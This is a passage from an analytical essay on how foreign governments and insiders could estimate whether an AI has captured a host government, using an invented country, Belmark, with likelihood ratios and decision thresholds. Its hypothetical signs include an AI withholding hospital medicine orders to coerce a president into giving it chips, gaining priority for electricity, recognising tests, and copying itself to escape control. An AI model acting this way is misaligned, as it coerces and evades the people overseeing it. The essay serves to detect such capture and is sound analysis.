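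AI models and human insiders pose different problems for investigators, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the dangers from the two "functionally indistinguishable". Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow on and off for two decades, worked from one office, and investigators could follow him home. An AI can work in fifty ministries at once. But investigators who hold its weights can test it in a way they could never have tested Hanssen. They can run a copy on the same case many times, changing one detail each time, to see whether its advice shifts when its own electricity is at stake. The AI might recognise the test, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that behaviour in artificial tests does not necessarily carry over to real use.

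Their advice also assumes that the government wants to catch an unreliable AI. In a host government, the security office reports to the ruler who invited the AI in, and may use the AI to read the staff's messages. Such an office is more likely to catch the engineer who spoke to a foreign diplomat than the AI she was worried about. Monitoring would be more reliable if the monitors reported to several institutions, such as a court, a legislature and the president, and kept their records on machines the AI couldn't reach.

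### Who gains from the accusation

A rival state could claim that an AI has taken over the government to justify bombing the host's data centre or to persuade others to impose sanctions. Exiles may make the claim to win money and recognition, since rule by a machine sounds more urgent than rule by a corrupt president. The AI's original developer may make it to get the system back or to shift blame for the AI's actions onto the host.

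The host may also falsely accuse its own AI. After losing a war, a president could say that the AI had deceived or threatened him, because he is less likely to go to prison if people believe he wasn't in control. Investigators could check his claim against his generals' notes from before the war. If the notes show that he demanded the invasion while the AI advised against it, they contradict his story. Ministers can also accuse one another of serving the AI, and a government that starts hunting for "the AI's agents" may purge people who only defended a useful system.

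A rival's accusation is still some evidence of capture, despite the rival's motive, because it has even more reason to warn the world if the host really is captured. Suppose it would accuse the host with probability 0.9 if the AI were in charge and 0.6 if it weren't. The accusation would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 10% estimate of capture only to about 14%. The same accusation from an ally that would lose income from the host by speaking out would be much more surprising if it were false.

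An accuser can also make a charge more credible by making it easy to disprove. A rival government might name the building, give the date of the ignored order, and offer to lift its sanctions if neutral inspectors find that the off switch works. Exiles who refuse to let anyone else question their witness deserve less trust, however moving the story is.

### False alarms and missed captures

A foreign government has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. In the simplest case, acting on a false alarm does harm *C*, acting on a real capture prevents harm *B*, and *p* is the probability of capture. Acting is worthwhile if *p × B* is greater than *(1 − p) × C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C / (B + C)*.

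Suppose that stopping the sharing of military secrets with the host would do 2 units of harm if the host were free and prevent 18 if it were captured. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of capture is above 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. Bombing the data centre might do 80 units of harm if the alarm were false and prevent 120 if it were real, so its threshold is 40%. A government that put the chance of capture at 20% should stop sharing secrets but not bomb the data centre. These figures are invented. The benefit of bombing would be much smaller if the AI had copies elsewhere.

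A false alarm could push the host towards what its accusers feared, because a government under threat of attack may expel inspectors and give the AI control of its air defences. False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron admitted that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion, and parliament voted no. UN inspectors later confirmed that the attack had used sarin, a nerve agent.

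Missing a real capture could be worse than making a false accusation, because the mistake may be impossible to correct. The AI would have time to spread copies of itself, and if Shulman is right, its host would soon become too dangerous to attack. But if governments took drastic action over even a small chance of capture, any rival or exile with a plausible story could start a war, and more of them would have a reason to invent such a story.

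The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale of warning levels that could help governments match their response to the evidence. The second level covers scattered incidents in real use. The fourth includes cases where three or more indicators appear together, along with evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At the fifth, attempts to correct the AI no longer work. Successful concealment leaves little evidence, so a foreign government that waited for proof of it could respond too late.

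Early action is easier to defend if the government can reverse it and learn something from it. It could move its most sensitive secrets out of the host's reach, ask for an inspection, and offer safe passage to the engineer and her family. If the host turned out not to be captured, the government could restore the host's access within weeks, and it would still have the engineer's written account.

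## Combining the signs into a judgement

A foreign ministry deciding whether to keep sharing secrets with a host government needs a single estimate of how likely it is that the AI has captured that government. It will usually have to base this estimate on several signs that are partly connected and not all reliable. This section uses an invented country, Belmark, as an example. The numbers are illustrative, and an analyst working on a real country would have to replace all of them.

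Belmark took in an AI three years ago. A neighbouring ally shares military intelligence with Belmark and has kept a file on its government since before the AI arrived. The ally's analyst initially put the chance that the AI had captured the government at 2%. Four signs on her list have since appeared.

During a cold January, Belmark's grid operator cut power to factories but not to the AI's data centre. Over two years, the government removed a clearly higher share of officials who distrusted the AI than of comparable colleagues. The finance ministry's published override rate fell from 9% to 2%. A health official told one of the ally's diplomats that the president had refused to give the AI half of the army's spare chips. She said the AI then stopped processing the hospitals' orders for medicine, and that the president gave it the chips after nine days.

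| Sign | Probability if captured | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity priority for the AI | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Removal of sceptics | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Falling override rate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Refusal reversed after the AI withheld services | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |

Belmark is not racing to build better AI than its rivals, which would make the electricity priority much weaker evidence.

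If the analyst multiplies the four ratios, she gets 72, which raises the odds of capture from 1:49 to 72:49, a probability of about 60%. But she is then assuming that the signs are independent and that the health official's story is true.

### Signs with a shared cause

*Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) explains when likelihood ratios can be multiplied. In its example, a DNA match has a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness who recognises the defendant has a ratio of 5. If the two are independent once we know whether the defendant left the DNA, the combined ratio is 500. If the eyewitness heard about the DNA match first, she is more likely to recognise him whether or not he was there, so her ratio falls to 3 and the combined ratio falls to 300.

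In Belmark, the data centre's priority for electricity and the falling override rate may both come from reliance on the AI. A government that can't run its hospitals without the AI will keep the data centre on in a power shortage. Its officials will also have less time and skill to check the AI's work, so they will override it less.

Out of 100 captured governments, 60 would give the AI priority for electricity, and in 54 of those the override rate would also fall. Out of 100 governments that shelter an AI but are not captured, 30 would give it priority. Most of those 30 rely heavily on their AI, so the analyst expects the override rate to fall in 27 of them, rather than the 18 she would expect if the two signs were independent. The two signs together are therefore only twice as likely under capture (54 against 27), the same ratio as for electricity priority alone. Counting the pair as 2,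 she gets a combined ratio of 48 and a probability of capture of about 49%.

People often miss this kind of overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2017) paid people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw those four numbers, and another saw the 12 followed by the averages of 12 with each of the other three (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group knew how its numbers were produced and could have worked out the originals, but anyone who averaged the four messages got 9.88, because the 12 had been counted several times.

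On average, the second group gave the repeated number too much weight. Most people either corrected for the repetition fully or hardly corrected at all. In another version, Enke and Zimmermann had the same people work with both kinds of message, and the vast majority then got it right. The analyst could therefore show her colleagues the 60% and the 49% side by side and note which signs share a cause.

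### One official's story

The ratio of 8 for the reversed refusal would be right if the analyst had seen the reversal herself. She has only a report of it, so she first needs to ask how likely it is that the reversal happened, and then how strongly it would indicate capture. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* calls this "cascaded" inference and gives the example of an imperfect witness who places a defendant at the scene of a crime.

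Suppose that when no such reversal has taken place, a false report of one still appears 10% of the time, through a misunderstanding, a rumour or a lie. Suppose also that every real reversal gets reported. Out of 100 captured governments, 40 would have a real reversal and six of the other 60 would produce a false report, making 46 reports. Out of 100 other governments, five would have a real one and 9.5 of the remaining 95 would produce a false report, making 14.5. The ratio for the report is therefore

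*(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.46 / 0.145 ≈ 3.2*

With this in place of the 8, the combined ratio is about 19, and the probability of capture falls from 49% to 28%.

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, use the same reasoning to show how much a small error rate can matter. Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a large database, and the odds that he left the sample were 1 to 1,000 before the test. If one person in a billion has the matching profile and the laboratory never makes mistakes, the match raises the odds to a million to one in favour. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 tests, the match raises the odds to only ten to one.

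It would be an example of the false positive fallacy to conclude from a 10% rate of false reports that the health official's story is 90% likely to be true. Real reversals are rare, so false reports make up a large share of the reports. Even after taking the other signs into account, the chance that the reversal happened is only about 49%.

The 10% is a guess. If false reports appeared only 1% of the time, the estimate of capture would be about 46%, and if they appeared 30% of the time, about 17%. The AI might also suppress some true stories. If half of the real reversals in captured governments stayed secret, the ratio for the report would fall from 3.2 to 1.8. The analyst should also check whether the health official supplied the list of removed sceptics, because if she did, both of the strongest signs could come from one dishonest or mistaken witness.

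### Other starting estimates

Nobody can show that 2% is the right place to start, so the analyst repeats the calculation with 0.5% and 5%.

| Calculation | Combined ratio | From 0.5% | From 2% | From 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four signs treated as independent | 72 | 27% | 60% | 79% |
| Electricity and overrides counted together | 48 | 19% | 49% | 72% |
| Health official's report discounted | 19 | 9% | 28% | 50% |

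The two corrections matter about as much as the choice of prior. A prior of 0.5% without the corrections gives 27%, almost the same result as a prior of 2% with them.

The results could still be too high. Fenton and Neil point out that a likelihood ratio can mislead if the two explanations it compares leave out a third. Here the ratio compares capture with every other explanation, so the analyst's "otherwise" column has to include the possibility that a company or faction is acting through the AI, which might cause all four signs at once.

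Suppose there was initially a 4% chance that the company that maintains the data centre was secretly running Belmark through the AI, and that company control would produce the four signs as often as capture would. Company control was initially twice as likely as capture, so it is still twice as likely after the signs are observed. If the analyst keeps the averages in her table, the probability of capture by the AI is about 20%, control by the company about 40%, and everything else about 40%. The probability of capture falls from 28% because the signs would appear together in uncaptured governments more often than her multiplication allowed.

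The ally has no evidence against the company, so its analyst keeps the estimate of 28% and adds a warning. The minister should hear this warning, since an ally that wants to keep its secrets from an AI presumably wants to keep them from a company too.

### How likely is likely enough

The ally's possible responses range from asking for a visit to the data centre to cutting Belmark off from the outside world, and each needs its own threshold. Under the rule already used for false alarms and missed captures, the ally should act when the probability of capture is above *F / (F + M)*, where *F* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* is the harm from failing to act on a real capture. The threshold is 10% if *M* is nine times *F*, and 50% if they are equal.

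Doctors use a version of this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit / harm), which is equivalent. Criminal courts set theirs much higher because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. By that ratio, a jury should convict only when the odds of guilt are at least ten to one, a probability of about 91%. A foreign ministry that waited for that much certainty would be treating a false alarm as ten times as bad as missing a real capture.

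For Belmark, the analyst estimates the harms associated with four responses. For a miss, the analyst counts only the harm that the response would have prevented, since most of the damage from a captured government would happen whatever the ally did.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Does 28% support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to inspect the data centre | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes |
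| Stop sharing military secrets | 2 | 18 | 10% | Yes |
| Stop selling chips to Belmark | 10 | 30 | 25% | Barely |
| Isolate Belmark by ending trade and banking links | 50 | 50 | 50% | No |

On these figures the ally should ask for an inspection and stop sharing secrets. The case for a chip embargo is weak, because it disappears if the estimate drops by four percentage points. Isolation isn't justified unless the analyst's starting estimate was 5% or above, and even then the arguments for and against it are about equal. If her starting estimate was 0.5%, her final estimate of 9% supports only the inspection.

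Isolation is less violent than bombing, but its threshold here is higher than the 40% for bombing in the earlier example. Cutting trade would hurt Belmark's people whether or not the AI was in charge. It would also leave the AI running, and a government with no other partners might depend on the AI even more. Isolation could therefore prevent less harm, which raises the threshold.

Officials who raised the probability from 28% to 40% "to be on the safe side" would count the danger twice, because the harm assigned to a missed capture already reflects how bad capture would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors define a disease by the same event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The event then affects both the probability of the disease and the benefit of treating it.

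### Whether to check first

Before acting, the ally could try to learn more. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between them, because only there could its result change the decision.

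Suppose inspectors ask Belmark's engineers to switch off the AI for an hour. Suppose also that this test succeeds in 95% of governments that aren't captured and in 40% of captured ones, which may comply because they expect to turn the AI back on. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 12 (0.6 / 0.05) for capture, and a success has a ratio of about 0.42 (0.4 / 0.95).

The inspection could change the decision about sharing military secrets, which has a threshold of 10%, only if the estimate beforehand is between about 1% and 21%. The estimate is 28%, and even a successful shutdown would lower it only to 14%, so the ally should stop sharing now rather than wait several months for inspectors. The inspection could change the decision about isolation if the estimate beforehand is between about 8% and 70%. A failed shutdown would raise the estimate from 28% to 82%, well past the threshold for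 isolation, so it makes sense to wait for the result before cutting off trade.

These ranges ignore the downsides of the inspection itself. If requesting one would offend a friendly government or warn a captured one, the useful range is narrower. The ally might also restore access to some secrets after a successful shutdown to reward cooperation, even though the calculation doesn't quite support doing so.

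### Wording the report

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence assigns words to ranges of probability in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, and "likely" 55% to 80%. On this scale, the analyst's first calculation made it likely that the AI had captured Belmark. Correcting for dependence lowered this to a roughly even chance, and discounting the doubtful report lowered it to unlikely.

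The report should include the probability as a number, because a minister who reads "unlikely" may stop reading, even though 28% is high enough for the ally to stop sharing secrets. "Unlikely" also covers both 21%, which is too low to support a chip embargo, and 44%, which is clearly high enough.

American intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to state probabilities as percentages. The CIA's *IC's Struggle to Express* describes an experiment in January 1976 in which the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages in two of its main report series. A writer for The Cipher Brief who has worked on thousands of assessments objects that precise percentages make analysts argue over trivial differences, and says that very few of those assessments used the directive's scale. The objection has some force here, since nobody can tell a 28% chance of capture from a 31% one. Giving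 the range of 9% to 50% alongside the 28% estimate shows how rough the estimate is while making clear which responses it supports.

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for an estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate that capture is 50% likely. The directive forbids agencies to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may take "low confidence" to mean "improbable". A paper from National Intelligence University notes that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently.

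Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, suggest splitting confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move the estimate. They found in an experiment that each of these affected national security professionals' views of high-stakes decisions in a different way. The estimate for Belmark is weak on all three, because the strongest evidence comes from one official, reasonable people could disagree about the prior, and one further discovery could move the estimate a long way.

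The report to the minister might begin like this:

> The AI is unlikely to have captured Belmark's government. We put the chance at 28%, and other reasonable starting estimates give results from 9% to 50%. We have low confidence in this judgement because the strongest evidence is one official's unconfirmed account.

The report should then record any dissent with its reasons. Suppose a second analyst objects that the team counted only the signs that appeared. Belmark has made no sudden turn against its own interests in the past year. On the earlier rates for such turns (20% of years under capture, 1.25% otherwise), a year without one has a ratio of about 0.8 and lowers the estimate from 28% to 24%, which is below the threshold for the chip embargo. If the team averaged the two analysts' figures, the minister wouldn't learn that their estimates lead to different decisions on the embargo. In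 its directive, ODNI asks agencies to point out significant differences of this kind to readers.

The minister also needs to know what could change the estimate most, which for the ally is whether the president's refusal was really reversed. Confirmation would restore the ratio of 8 and raise the estimate to 49%, while proof that the story was false would lower it to about 7%. Foreign companies that sell medicine to Belmark's hospitals will have dated records of the hospitals' orders. A nine-day gap just after the refusal would support the official's story, though a software fault could also have caused it. If the orders never stopped, the story is probably wrong.

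The people who write and read such reports may also be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, studied about 2,000 national security officials. The Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025) reports that he analysed more than 60,000 assessments by these officials, who came from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that they tended to be overconfident. If Belmark's analyst is overconfident too, and her combined ratio should be 10 instead of 19, the probability of capture is 17%.

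### What an insider can do

The health official doesn't have to wonder whether someone invented her story. If she saw the president's refusal, the stopped orders and the message giving way, she can use the full ratio of 8, which gives 49% with the ally's other figures. But she may also know something the diplomat doesn't. If a fault had already stopped the hospitals' orders twice before the president refused anything, for example, the sequence of events would be much weaker evidence.

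In other respects she may be worse placed than the ally. She doesn't know how often governments without an AI remove officials or give way under pressure, and the AI may have selected the files she relies on. She has also watched colleagues lose their jobs, which could make her see the AI's influence everywhere or persuade her that it is safer not to look.

Unlike an outsider, she could keep a dated paper record, ask pharmacists to practise ordering medicine by telephone, and find out who else saw the refusal. A manual ordering system would help if the AI broke down, even if it had no aims of its own, so a false alarm would do little harm and she needs very little evidence before acting.

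With the support of a minister who has the authority, she could also arrange for the AI to be refused something it wants but the hospitals don't need, such as the second data link in the earlier example. Using the figures from that example, her estimate would fall from 49% to about 25% if the refusal held, and rise to about 87% if it failed. If she ran the test alone, she might only attract attention.

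Speaking out is riskier for her than for the ally. The ally would have to apologise if it were wrong, but she could go to prison whether or not she is right. She might therefore stay silent at 49% even though her country would be better off if she spoke. A safe way to report would bring her threshold for speaking out closer to the one that is best for her country.

American intelligence analysts have such a route. Under the directive, analysts who think someone has distorted an assessment first use their own agency's procedures. If those fail or wouldn't keep their names confidential, they can go to an independent ombudsman at ODNI, who can start an inquiry. The ombudsman deals with the quality of analysis, not AI. A similar office in Belmark would be little use if it let the AI sort its complaints or reported only to the president. The health official might do better to go to a judge, a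 member of parliament from another party, or a doctor who could confirm that the medicine had stopped arriving.

If she tells the ally's diplomat that she now thinks capture is about as likely as not, the ally's analyst shouldn't count her 49% estimate as a fifth sign. That estimate comes mostly from the reversal, which is already in the calculation. A copy of the president's written refusal or the name of a second witness would be new evidence.
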